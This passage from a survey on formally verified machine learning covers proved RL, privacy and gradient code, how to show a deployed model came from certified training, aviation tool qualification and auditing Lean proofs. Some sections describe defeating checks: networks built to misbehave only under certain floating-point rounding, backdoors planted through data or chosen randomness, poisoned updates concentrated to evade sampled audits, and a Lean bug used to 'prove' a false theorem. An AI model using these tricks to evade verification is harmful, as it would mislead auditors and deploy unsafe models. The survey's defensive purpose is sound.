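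The program solved the 19-computer problem in 92 seconds, including 30 seconds in the solver. SoPlex could not find an exact solution for larger rings. The TCB now contains Isabelle's code exporter and Scala's compiler and runtime. Like CertRL's algorithms, this one plans from given transition probabilities, so the project does not cover learning from samples.

### Including rounding in the proof

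Schäffeler and Abdulaziz avoided rounding by using exact fractions, which are slow. Kohlen and colleagues point out that this slowness kept earlier verified programs for MDPs from competing with ordinary ones. Their program uses floating-point numbers, and its proof covers the rounding.

Suppose a program uses value iteration to calculate the chance that a system reaches a goal. On each attempt, the system succeeds with probability 0.0001, fails with probability 0.0001, and otherwise tries again, so its true chance of success is 0.5. Value iteration starts from an estimate of 0, and its first round raises the estimate to 0.0001. If the program stops when a round changes the estimate by less than 0.001, it reports 0.0001 after that first round. The bound *γθ*/(1 − *γ*) cannot rule out this error because the problem has no discounting.

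Interval iteration starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 and updates both. After one round, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.9999, so the program continues until they are close together. The true answer stays between the bounds despite rounding, because the program tells the processor to round every step of the lower bound down and every step of the upper bound up.

Kohlen and colleagues proved this in Isabelle and refined the algorithm to LLVM's low-level language, which many compilers use internally. They put the result into mcsta, where it was competitive with the best unverified tools. The trusted computing base still includes the LLVM compiler, the processor's arithmetic and the unverified parts of mcsta.

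### Verified noise for differential privacy

Differential privacy requires random noise with exactly the right distribution. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) describes SampCert, a Lean library of verified programs for generating this noise. Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its privacy products, so SampCert is closer to everyday use than the projects above.

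Earlier software often approximated the noise with floating-point numbers, and attackers could use the rounding to break the privacy guarantee. SampCert instead generates whole-number noise with exact arithmetic. For the hospital's patient count, it adds a whole number *z* with probability proportional to exp(−*ε*|*z*|). If one patient's record changes the true count from 42 to 43, the distance from the true count to any published number changes by at most 1, so the probability of publishing that number changes by a factor of at most exp(*ε*).

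The program draws the size of *z* and then flips a coin for its sign. If it draws "minus zero", it has to start again, because otherwise zero would come up twice as often as it should. If a programmer forgot this step with *ε* = 0.21, the largest ratio would rise from 1.23 to about 2.47, and the true *ε* would be about 0.90. The output would still look like ordinary noise, but in SampCert the proof would fail.

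Lean cannot compile these programs directly, because they are defined as functions that assign a real-valued probability to each outcome. The developers therefore supply a C++ function for each basic operation. The function for a random byte, for example, reads one byte from the operating system's random number source. These functions and one that starts the program total 57 lines, all in the TCB because no Lean proof covers them.

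Amazon instead translates the programs into Dafny and then into Python, so its TCB includes those translations. The Python version was more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation of the same Gaussian method. IBM's diffprivlib was faster when the noise was small, but it uses floating-point numbers for some of its calculations.

The proofs also helped make SampCert faster. It has two algorithms for the same distribution, one faster for small amounts of noise and the other faster for large amounts. Because both are proved correct, the program can switch between them without putting privacy at risk.

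A verified noise generator does not make the surrounding program private. The code for Backpropagation Clipping divided the sensitivity by 4,096, and SampCert would have correctly generated the weak noise that the code requested. De Medeiros and colleagues also proved some complete queries private, but when they published, Amazon had deployed only the noise generators. Their proofs do not cover attacks that measure the program's running time, which they leave to future work.

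### Gradient code with an assumed matrix library

Selsam and colleagues used an early version of Lean to build Certigrad, a system for training models that include random steps. They proved that the gradients it calculates are unbiased, meaning that their average over the random choices equals the true gradient of the expected loss.

A small example shows how a proof exposes a bug. The softplus function is log(1 + e^*x*). Suppose a programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + e^*x*). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean reduces the claim to

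1/(1 + e^*x*) = e^*x*/(1 + e^*x*),

which is false in general. The right-hand side is the correct formula. At *x* = 2, the faulty code would return 0.12 instead of 0.88. While proving Certigrad correct, the developers found two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores results for reuse.

Certigrad's theorem is about real numbers and formally defined matrix operations. To run the system, the developers replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers and the matrix operations with Eigen, an ordinary C++ library. They acknowledge that using floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification, and that the theorem now depends on Eigen doing the same calculations as the formal operations.

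Training a model on the MNIST digits with Certigrad reduced the loss at the same rate as training it with TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7 per cent longer. Verification therefore slowed training only slightly, but most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which Eigen, an unverified library, performed. The theorem also does not establish that training converges.

### TorchLean

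TorchLean, a newer Lean library with an interface like PyTorch's, represents a network as a graph of basic operations. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) prove in *TorchLean* that if the gradient rule for each operation is correct, backpropagation through the graph gives the exact derivative of the whole network over the real numbers. For *y* = *x* · *x*, for example, *x* affects *y* through both factors, and each contributes *x* to the gradient. The program has to add the two contributions to get 2*x*, and would wrongly return *x* if it overwrote the first with the second.

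A second theorem covers TorchLean's compiler, which turns the graph into a form that Lean can execute. According to TorchLean's *Proof Systems Beyond Bounds*, if compilation succeeds, the compiled form gives the same values as the original graph for every input. The theorem does not yet cover graphs that contain mean squared error, a common loss function.

Neither theorem covers the code that runs on a graphics processor, which is written in Nvidia's CUDA language. George and colleagues list this code as trusted or separately validated. They treat Lean's built-in 32-bit arithmetic the same way, because it is opaque to Lean's kernel.

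TorchLean also has its own bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic, which proofs can use. In one experiment, refining a controller with this arithmetic took 1,212 seconds, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds an ordinary Python version took. The comparison is between whole programs, so the arithmetic may not account for all of the difference.

Most practical work therefore has to use the built-in arithmetic. TorchLean uses this fast arithmetic even when it rechecks bounds for a digit classifier, so its "Lean-verified" results depend on that arithmetic.

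For reinforcement learning, TorchLean contains both a proof that Bellman operators are contractions and a working version of PPO. The proof does not cover PPO, so PPO stays in the TCB.

### Printing GPU code from a proved representation

Koonce's *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* connects its proof more closely to the code that runs on the graphics processor. It represents each gradient calculation as a Lean data structure whose nodes stand for operations such as multiplying by a matrix or setting some entries to zero. A theorem establishes that the calculation this structure describes is the network's exact gradient. For each node, a small program called the printer then writes one instruction in StableHLO, a text format for machine learning operations. The IREE compiler turns the text into code for the graphics processor.

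The project has similar proofs for whole training steps of two image networks, including the weight updates. The theorem does not cover inputs exactly at the corner of a function such as ReLU.

Koonce names the parts that must be trusted. Nobody has formally defined what StableHLO text means, so no proof can establish that the printer's output matches the data structure. IREE has no proof either. The gradient theorem is about real numbers, but the processor uses 32-bit numbers.

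Koonce tests these parts instead. The compiled code agreed with an independent NumPy calculation to about one part in a million. After one step on a small digit network, the training program's loss matched that of a second version, built with the JAX library and a different compiler, to within about 0.0000002. An independent checker also re-examined 49 of the proofs.

Koonce also proved limits on the rounding errors. The proofs assume that each basic operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. This is true of standard 32-bit arithmetic except for extremely small numbers. The next table compares the limits with measurements from a network that classified 97.8 per cent of digits correctly.

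| Effect of rounding | Proved limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the network's output scores | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
| Change in the gradient at the output | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| Change in one update to the last layer's weights | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |
| ReLU neurons switched on or off by mistake | 0, if no input is too close to zero | 0 of 29.5 million |

### Why worst-case rounding bounds are so loose

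The proved limit on the change in the output scores is 5,100, about 300 million times the measured change. A shift that large could change any of the network's answers, so the limit is too weak to support a claim about them.

A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from. The network has 784 inputs, two layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs, and no weight is larger than 0.6. If every input is at most 1, a neuron in the first layer can output at most 784 × 0.6 ≈ 470. A neuron in the second layer can output at most 512 × 0.6 × 470 ≈ 144,000, and a final score can reach about 44 million. Each score depends on sums of 784, 512 and 512 terms. If every rounding error is as large as possible and none cancel, the relative error is about 1,808 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.000108. Multiplying this by 44 million gives about 4,800, close to the proved limit.

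Real networks are far from this case. Most weights are much smaller than the largest one, and positive and negative terms cancel, so the scores do not reach the millions. Rounding errors also go in both directions. If they were independent, 784 of them would typically add up to about √784 = 28 times a single error, not 784 times. The worst-case proof uses only the largest possible size of each number, so it cannot account for either fact, and every extra layer multiplies the resulting overestimate.

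Koonce concludes that beyond very small networks, it is better to calculate a bound for each actual result. Interval iteration does this by carrying a lower and an upper bound through the calculation. This adds work to every run, whereas a general theorem needs to be proved only once.

### Attacks through rounding errors

Koonce's measurements come from ordinary training of one small network. Rounding matters more when someone chooses the inputs or weights to exploit it, or when an answer is very close to a limit.

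Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked robustness verifiers. They searched for inputs that disproved one verifier's claims about an existing trained network, and they constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that the search started from artificial inputs. Its own attack started from unaltered test images and changed the network's answer with alterations smaller than the certified limit.

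A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations and still be wrong about the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that such verifiers bound the output the network would have with exact arithmetic. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, so its output can depend on the order and precision of the operations.

Suppose a hidden neuron calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The exact answer is 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0, because 16,777,217 needs one binary digit too many and rounds to 16,777,216. The answer is 1 again with 64-bit numbers, or if the machine does the subtraction first. A dishonest trainer could make the rest of the network behave well when this neuron gives 1 and badly when it gives 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would approve this network, even though it misbehaves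 on a customer's machine that computes 0.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect their environment in roughly this way, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They argue that a verifier could avoid the problem only by covering every way the deployed machine might carry out the calculation, which takes much more computing. Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier also ignores rounding in the network, so its users must either trust that rounding does not matter, or fix the deployment environment and leave a margin for error.

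### What each project proves, tests and trusts

Every project in the table also depends on a proof assistant and on the hardware.

| Project | Proved | Tested | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L\* in Lean | The learner stops with an automaton no larger than necessary, which is correct if the teacher never confirms a wrong one | An example run with random words | The teacher; Lean's compiler and runtime |
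| Approximate policy iteration | The algorithm, its error bound and the checker for the solver's answers | Speed on rings of up to 19 computers | Isabelle's code exporter; Scala; that the solver is deterministic |
| Interval iteration | The algorithm and its LLVM code, including rounding | Speed on standard benchmarks | The LLVM compiler; the rest of mcsta |
| SampCert | The noise has the right distribution and gives the stated privacy | Speed against two other programs | 57 lines of C++ and Lean's compiler, or the translation to Python; the source of random bytes |
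| Certigrad | Gradients are unbiased over the real numbers | Training against TensorFlow | Eigen and the code that connects it to Lean; floating-point arithmetic |
| TorchLean | Gradients are exact over the real numbers for supported graphs; its compiler preserves their meaning | Example models; some agreement between GPU routines and their specifications | GPU routines; built-in 32-bit arithmetic |
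| Koonce's project | Gradients are exact over the real numbers; rounding errors have (very loose) limits | Results against NumPy and JAX | The printer; the meaning of StableHLO; the IREE compiler; the processor's 32-bit arithmetic |

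## Showing that the certified training procedure produced the deployed model

A proof about a training program covers every run of that program, but it cannot show that a particular model came from such a run. Suppose a company proves that its DP-SGD code protects patients' privacy, but an engineer trains the model for release with last month's version, which added too little noise. The theorem is still true, but the released model has no privacy guarantee, and nobody can tell this from the weights. The guarantee also depends on which program ran, what data and settings it used, and whether the resulting file is the one in use.

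Regulators, customers and training partners may all need evidence that the certified procedure produced the deployed model. A regulator may ask about the training data because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information on its type and origin. A customer may have bought a model because its maker promised to train it without personal data. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each sends updates from its own training to a central server, which combines them. A partner could skip the step that removes personal information, or save money by training on only part of its data. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) observe in *VerifiableFL* that people currently accept claims about training based on the provider's reputation.

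### Custody of the training data

Most ways of showing where a model came from start with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Finding two files with the same hash is infeasible in practice, so a trainer who publishes a dataset's hash before training cannot later substitute another dataset unnoticed.

A Merkle tree lets the trainer reveal one record without revealing the rest. The trainer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that one record belongs to a dataset of a million, the trainer supplies the record and about 20 hashes. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the published one.

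The root fixes the data but cannot show that they are labelled correctly. If a hospital mislabelled its scans before calculating the root, every later check would still pass. Whoever collected and labelled the data therefore stays in the TCB.

It is harder to show that a trainer did *not* use a record, because the checker needs a complete account of what entered each training step. A reworded copy of the record also has a different hash, so comparing hashes would not detect it.

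### Re-running the training

The most direct check is to run the same program on the same data and compare the resulting weights with those of the deployed model. The two must match bit for bit, because a checker who accepts small differences may also accept a small undeclared change. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

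Parallel hardware often prevents an exact match, because rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small processors. *DASH* (2026) explains that it may add their results in the order they finish, which varies from run to run.

The order also depends on how the trainer divides the work among machines. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model on four graphics processors instead of two, and some of its next-word predictions changed before any training. 18 times as many predictions changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

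Many machine learning libraries have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine. An auditor with different hardware needs more than this. Donaghy and colleagues fixed each of the following:

- **Additions.** Every type of processor adds numbers in the same order, and so do the machines in a cluster when they combine their results.
- **Rounding.** Some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, so the program always uses two.
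- **Very small numbers.** Apple's graphics processors treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so all the others have to do the same.
- **Random numbers.** Each one depends only on a published seed and its position in the sequence.
- **Data.** The order of the training text does not depend on the number of processors.

They used this method to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 graphics processors for about 28 days. They published the data, a hash for every step, and the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare its hash with the published one, so a large group of volunteers could check the whole run by dividing up the steps.

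Training took 5.2 times as long as with ordinary software on the same cluster. Partly because of this slowdown, OPEN-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower on standard tests.

Newer methods have lower overhead. Rhyner and colleagues' system, CertiSum, makes the order of additions irrelevant by avoiding rounding. A 32-bit number can hold a sum exactly if the sum needs no more than 24 binary digits. Products of 4-bit numbers are so short that, in one test, 99.2 per cent of the matrix results stayed within this limit regardless of the order of addition. CertiSum quickly checks whether a result is exact and uses a slower exact method if it cannot confirm this. Over 200 training steps, a model with 8 billion parameters had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA processors.

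*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shifts the work to the auditor. Its software repeats an NVIDIA processor's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, so the trainer can use the NVIDIA hardware as it is. The auditor still has to reproduce every other operation that rounds.

Matching weights show that two runs did the same calculation, but not that it was the right one. If the code mistakenly divides the sensitivity by 4,096, so will every repetition. Likewise, an auditor who replays a step with RepOps, the proprietary library behind OPEN-1B, could detect a faulty processor, but not a mistake that RepOps makes on every processor. The library is therefore in the TCB, along with the hash function and the people who do the replays.

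### Replaying a sample of the steps

Re-running the whole training process roughly doubles the computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that replays only about 1 per cent of steps. During training, the software keeps a signed log with fingerprints of the data and weights at each update. The software then repeats randomly chosen updates and checks that the declared program and data lead to the recorded weights. A checker can also use the log to check whether training used a particular piece of text.

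The chance of catching a dishonest trainer depends on how many updates are false. If the software checks each update independently with probability 0.01, it catches a single false update 1 per cent of the time. It catches at least one of 100 false updates 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of 459 about 99 per cent of the time. In Liu and Sharma's tests, detection was nearly certain for amounts of undeclared text large enough to poison a model, but the text was spread evenly over the run. A trainer who concentrated it in a few updates would be much more likely to avoid detection.

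The fast version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program. A trainer who could do so might forge the log, so this assumption is the weakest part of the TCB if the trainer has enough skill and motive.

### Attested hardware

Attestation relies on a signed statement from the machine that did the training, so the training doesn't have to be repeated. Some processors contain a separate secure processor with a private signing key. The secure processor hashes the code in a protected area of memory, then signs a report containing that hash. A checker uses the manufacturer's public records to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

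Guo and colleagues identify two weaknesses in earlier uses of attestation for federated learning. First, the attestation report usually described the code at the start of training, so it could not show whether a partner later skipped a step. Second, these systems kept secret keys in protected memory, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such secrets by observing side effects such as timing. An attacker with the keys could forge reports.

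The VerifiableFL system divides training into tasks and produces a signed record for each one, containing hashes of the task's code, inputs and outputs. The tasks run in "exclaves", areas that protect code and data from changes but are not designed to keep them secret. The only secret is the signing key, which never leaves the secure processor.

Suppose two hospitals train a model together. In each round:

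1. Each hospital's training task takes the shared model and the hospital's dataset, and produces an updated model.
2. A privacy task adds noise to the update.
3. The server's aggregation task combines the two noisy updates, and another task turns the result into the next shared model.

The auditor connects the records by matching each task's output hash with the next task's input hash. If a hospital skips adding noise, its training output goes directly to the aggregation task, and the auditor sees that a record is missing. If a hospital alters its dataset between rounds, the dataset's root changes. The auditor also compares every code hash with a list of approved programs, which could include a program with a proof. If the hospitals filter their data in a recorded task, the auditor can confirm that training used the filtered data without seeing that data.

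The auditor can check the records quickly. In a test with artificial records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, checking all the signatures and connections took 19 seconds.

A record shows only that at least one run of the code turned these inputs into these outputs. A hospital could therefore run the privacy task several times and submit the result with the least noise, unless the auditor controls the random numbers. This control also matters because a trainer could hide a backdoor by choosing the random numbers.

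VerifiableFL removes the hospitals and most of the federated learning software from the TCB. In their place, the guarantee depends on:

- **The vendor.** AMD designs the processor that isolates the tasks and vouches for the signing keys. If a task uses a graphics processor, NVIDIA's protection matters too.
- **Firmware.** AMD's proprietary firmware manages the keys and the rules about who may change memory.
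- **Physical security.** Guo and colleagues assume that nobody physically extracts a key from the chip, although the participants have the machines in their own buildings or rent them.
- **Supporting software.** This includes the code that calculates the hashes and the part of Linux that checks the dataset against its root.

The full design needs changes to AMD's firmware that Guo and colleagues could not make. Their prototype instead uses a virtual security chip, which is a program in a more privileged part of the same virtual machine. This gives slightly weaker protection than the full design would.

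Two rival governments may be unwilling to rely on a few manufacturers, even if two hospitals would accept it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, raise this objection to using such hardware for international agreements, and estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

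A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The trainer first publishes commitments to the weights and training data. A commitment resembles a hash, but the trainer can later prove facts about its contents. The trainer then proves that some set of values matches the commitments and satisfies every equation in the training step. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the calculation of the model's outputs, gradients and weight updates, and keeps the matrices secret.

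Such a proof is useful only if checking it is much quicker than repeating the training. Much of the work in training is computing long sums, and a method called sumcheck verifies a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the terms are the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the trainer claims the total is 9.

1. The trainer adds up the terms over *y* only and sends the result, *h*(*x*) = 7*x* + 1. The checker confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
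2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 5, for which *h*(5) = 36. The trainer sends *k*(*y*) = *g*(5, *y*) = 10 + 16*y*, and the checker confirms that *k*(0) + *k*(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 3, and confirms that *k*(3) and *g*(5, 3) are both 58.

If the trainer claimed a total of 10, the first formula would have to be wrong to pass the first test. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and real proofs choose the checker's random value from an enormous set, so the wrong formula almost certainly disagrees with the right one at that value. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds, but the trainer still has to process every term.

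*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) surveyed the overhead of proving training steps. The largest models with such proofs have 13 billion parameters, and the proofs cover only low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on to an existing model. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on one graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days to prove.

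*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. It combines the proofs for a whole run into one, which a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. Xia and colleagues note that figures from different systems are not directly comparable, and they could not find the size of the model used.

Full training is harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per training iteration for VGG-11, a small image network. Proofs of private training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, can take around 100 hours.

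Their own system has "proof of training" in its name, but it proves how well a finished model scores on test texts that an auditor chooses. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The proof does not show which data or program produced the model. ZkAudit, by contrast, begins with a proof that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Auditors can then ask further questions about both.

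Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues identify another gap, between the whole-number calculation that the proofs describe and the slightly different floating-point one that a graphics processor normally performs. The developers must either deploy the model that the whole-number calculation produces or show that the difference does not matter.

A design proposed in June 2026 would check samples of the actual floating-point work, using as evidence the trainer's commitments and records from devices that log traffic between machines. The estimated overhead for the trainer is about 2 to 10 per cent, compared with an earlier estimate of 500,000 times the cost of training. Nobody has built the system, and the proposal lists 13 open problems.

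A zero-knowledge proof removes the trainer and the trainer's hardware from the TCB, but the guarantee now depends on:

- **Cryptographic assumptions.** Some systems assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Others rely on hard problems about elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could solve.
- **The equations.** Someone has to translate the training procedure into equations. If they leave out the one for clipping, a run without clipping will have a valid proof.
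- **The checking program.** A bug could make it accept a false proof.

The program that creates the proof does not have to be trusted for the claim about training, because the checker rejects invalid proofs, but it must still be trusted to keep the data secret. A faulty version could put private information into the proof.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in their cost and in how much the checker has to see.

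| Method | Largest model tested | Cost to the trainer | Must the checker see the weights or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running steps (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion parameters | Training takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | Yes, both |
| Re-running with exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | 14 billion (8 billion in the test on both AMD and NVIDIA processors) | Each step takes 12 to 77% longer | Yes, both |
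| Signed log and sample replays (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long | The weights, and for some questions the data |
| Attested hardware (Guo and colleagues) | 124 million | Throughput falls by less than 12% | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | Proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step | No |

Re-running the training is the easiest method to justify when the training data can be public, because it needs no secret keys or special chips. If the data is private, attestation is the only one of these methods that hides the data and weights from the checker while adding only modest overhead.

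### From the trained weights to the model in use

All these methods end with a hash or commitment for the final weights. If the customer has the weights file, they can calculate its hash and compare the two. The hash changes if anyone alters the model after training, for example by storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory. Any such change needs its own record or proof, or it becomes part of the TCB.

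A customer who uses the model over the internet never sees the model file, and Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could secretly serve a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that an answer came from the committed model. One such system in their survey takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) with a model of 13 billion parameters. Attestable, a newer commercial system, has a self-reported speed of 53 tokens per second with a model of 31 billion parameters.

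### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation regulators faced a similar question about tools long before machine learning. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330, a developer must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means providing evidence that it works for its intended purpose. The strictest of DO-330's five levels of rigour applies to a tool that could introduce an error into software whose failure could be catastrophic, and a lower level applies to a tool that could only fail to detect an error.

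A program that trains a collision-avoidance network can introduce errors, because its output goes into the aircraft. Under this rule, the developer must either qualify the program or verify the weights it produces. If the developer uses a neural network verifier to check the weights, the rule applies to the verifier instead of the training program.

This closely resembles the test for belonging to the TCB, which asks whether a component could misbehave in a way the proof permits and so make the claim false. In both cases, a sufficient check on the output makes it unnecessary to rely on the tool that produced it. But the two tests can give different answers:

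- **What counts as a check.** DO-178C accepts reviews and tests as verification, so developers usually do not qualify a compiler if they test the compiled program thoroughly. An untested input could still expose a compiler bug, so the compiler stays in the TCB of a claim about every input.
- **What qualification achieves.** A qualified tool is still trusted. Qualification is evidence that it is trustworthy, which belongs beside its entry in the TCB.
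- **What the test covers.** The rule is about tools, while a TCB also includes hardware, data and assumptions about the world.

Verifying weights in the traditional way is difficult because no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed the idea of learning assurance, which applies the discipline of software development to training. Developers have to justify their choice of data, keep test data separate from training data, document the training process, and verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. They also have to record which versions of the data and software they used. These records help connect a model to its training, but they depend more on the developer's honesty and procedures than a signed log or zero-knowledge proof does.

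The European rules were not final in late 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 and had not yet published its responses to the comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning in June 2026.

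The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. An August 2025 presentation on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

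## Checking the theorem statement, the axioms and the proof checker

A mechanized proof that a learner works replaces trust in the learner with trust in the theorem statement, the axioms behind it and the program that checked the proof, each of which needs its own audit.

### Reading the statement

A proof assistant can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Somebody has to check that by reading the statement and the definitions it uses.

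A definition may not mean exactly what its name suggests. Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so it sets *x*/0 to 0. If a theorem defines a learner's average reward as the total reward divided by the number of steps, an episode with no steps has an average reward of 0. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, also sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the function has no derivative, such as at the corner of ReLU.

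In *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, the general correctness statement for ReLU is true by definition, because Koonce defined ReLU's gradient calculation as the derivative itself. Separate theorems, which exclude inputs at ReLU's corner, connect the derivative to the formula that the graphics processor uses. An auditor who read only the theorem names could easily rely on the wrong one.

A theorem can also be vacuous, which means that nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose a programmer wants a theorem about a learner whose discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1, but declares *γ* as a natural number:

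```lean
theorem learner_works (claim : Prop) (γ : Nat)
    (h1 : 0 < γ) (h2 : γ < 1) : claim := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1. The last line calls a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which derives a contradiction from `h1` and `h2`, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean therefore accepts the theorem for every `claim`, including false ones. Nobody can apply the theorem, because no *γ* meets its conditions. In a real project, the conflicting conditions may be in different files and much harder to notice.

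The usual remedy is to construct an example that meets the conditions. Vajjha and colleagues did this for CertRL's definition of an MDP. In their example, a turtle moves around a grid of 25 squares, collecting stars and avoiding red squares. It goes in the chosen direction with probability 3/4 and in the opposite direction with probability 1/4. They defined the states, actions, transitions and rewards in Rocq and proved that these satisfy CertRL's definition. If the definition had mistakenly required the probabilities of the next states to add to 2, this proof would have been impossible.

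The turtle does not show that the definition is strict enough, because it would also satisfy a definition that did not require the probabilities to add up to 1. An auditor can test the definition's strictness by trying to construct something it should exclude, such as an MDP whose probabilities add up to 0.9.

An example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions can also be too simple to show that they hold in practice. Koonce's theorems about rounding assume a limit on the relative error of each operation, and Koonce shows that exact arithmetic, which has zero error, satisfies this assumption. This rules out a contradiction, but neural networks don't run in exact arithmetic, so the example doesn't show whether the processor satisfies the assumption.

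Finally, the theorem's conclusion has to match the guarantee. CertRL's convergence theorem shows that the resulting policy is the best among *stationary* policies, which always treat a given state the same way. If a company promises that no policy, stationary or not, could do better, it also needs the textbook result that some stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy.

### Listing the axioms

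A proof may depend on an axiom in any of thousands of imported files, so auditors use a command to find them. In Lean, `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Rocq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three axioms are standard and harmless:

- **`propext`**: two statements that imply each other are equal.
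- **`Classical.choice`**: from the fact that a type has at least one element, one can obtain an element.
- **`Quot.sound`**: if a definition groups related objects together, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction, related objects become equal.

CertRL relies on comparable assumptions in Rocq, including that two functions are equal if they always give equal outputs.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. Lean lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the axiom `sorryAx` means that a proof is unfinished. The editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem that Lean has accepted, even if the theorem uses an earlier one whose proof contains `sorry`, so an auditor who looks only at the check mark will miss the gap.

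A project can also declare its own axioms. In a discussion of AI-written proofs of open problems, Jason Rute (2025) could imagine accepting an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to prove in Lean, but thought that every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

A theorem can depend on assumptions that do not appear in its list of axioms. All 421 theorems in Koonce's audit use only the three standard axioms. The assumption about rounding is not listed because it is a hypothesis of the theorems that need it. An auditor has to find such assumptions by reading the theorem statements.

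### Running compiled code inside a proof

Some proofs need long calculations, which a kernel performs slowly. Lean can instead compile the calculation, run it as machine code and accept the answer as an axiom. This adds the compiler to the TCB, along with every library function that has a separate fast version for compiled programs, because the fast version must agree with the definition that the proofs use.

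*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function whose definition and compiled code disagreed. The function extracts part of a text. If a program asked for one byte at an enormously high position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. It was therefore possible to prove in Lean that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and to derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction, with the blue check marks appearing as usual.

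Listing the axioms exposed the trick, because the list included a fourth axiom whose name contained `native_decide`, the method for running compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The kernel worked correctly throughout.

Floating-point arithmetic is an important case of the same problem for learning systems. Since *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), Lean has had a formal definition of floating-point numbers, but compiled programs still use the processor's arithmetic. The developers compared the two on a standard set of test cases, which is good evidence that they agree but does not prove it.

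### The de Bruijn criterion

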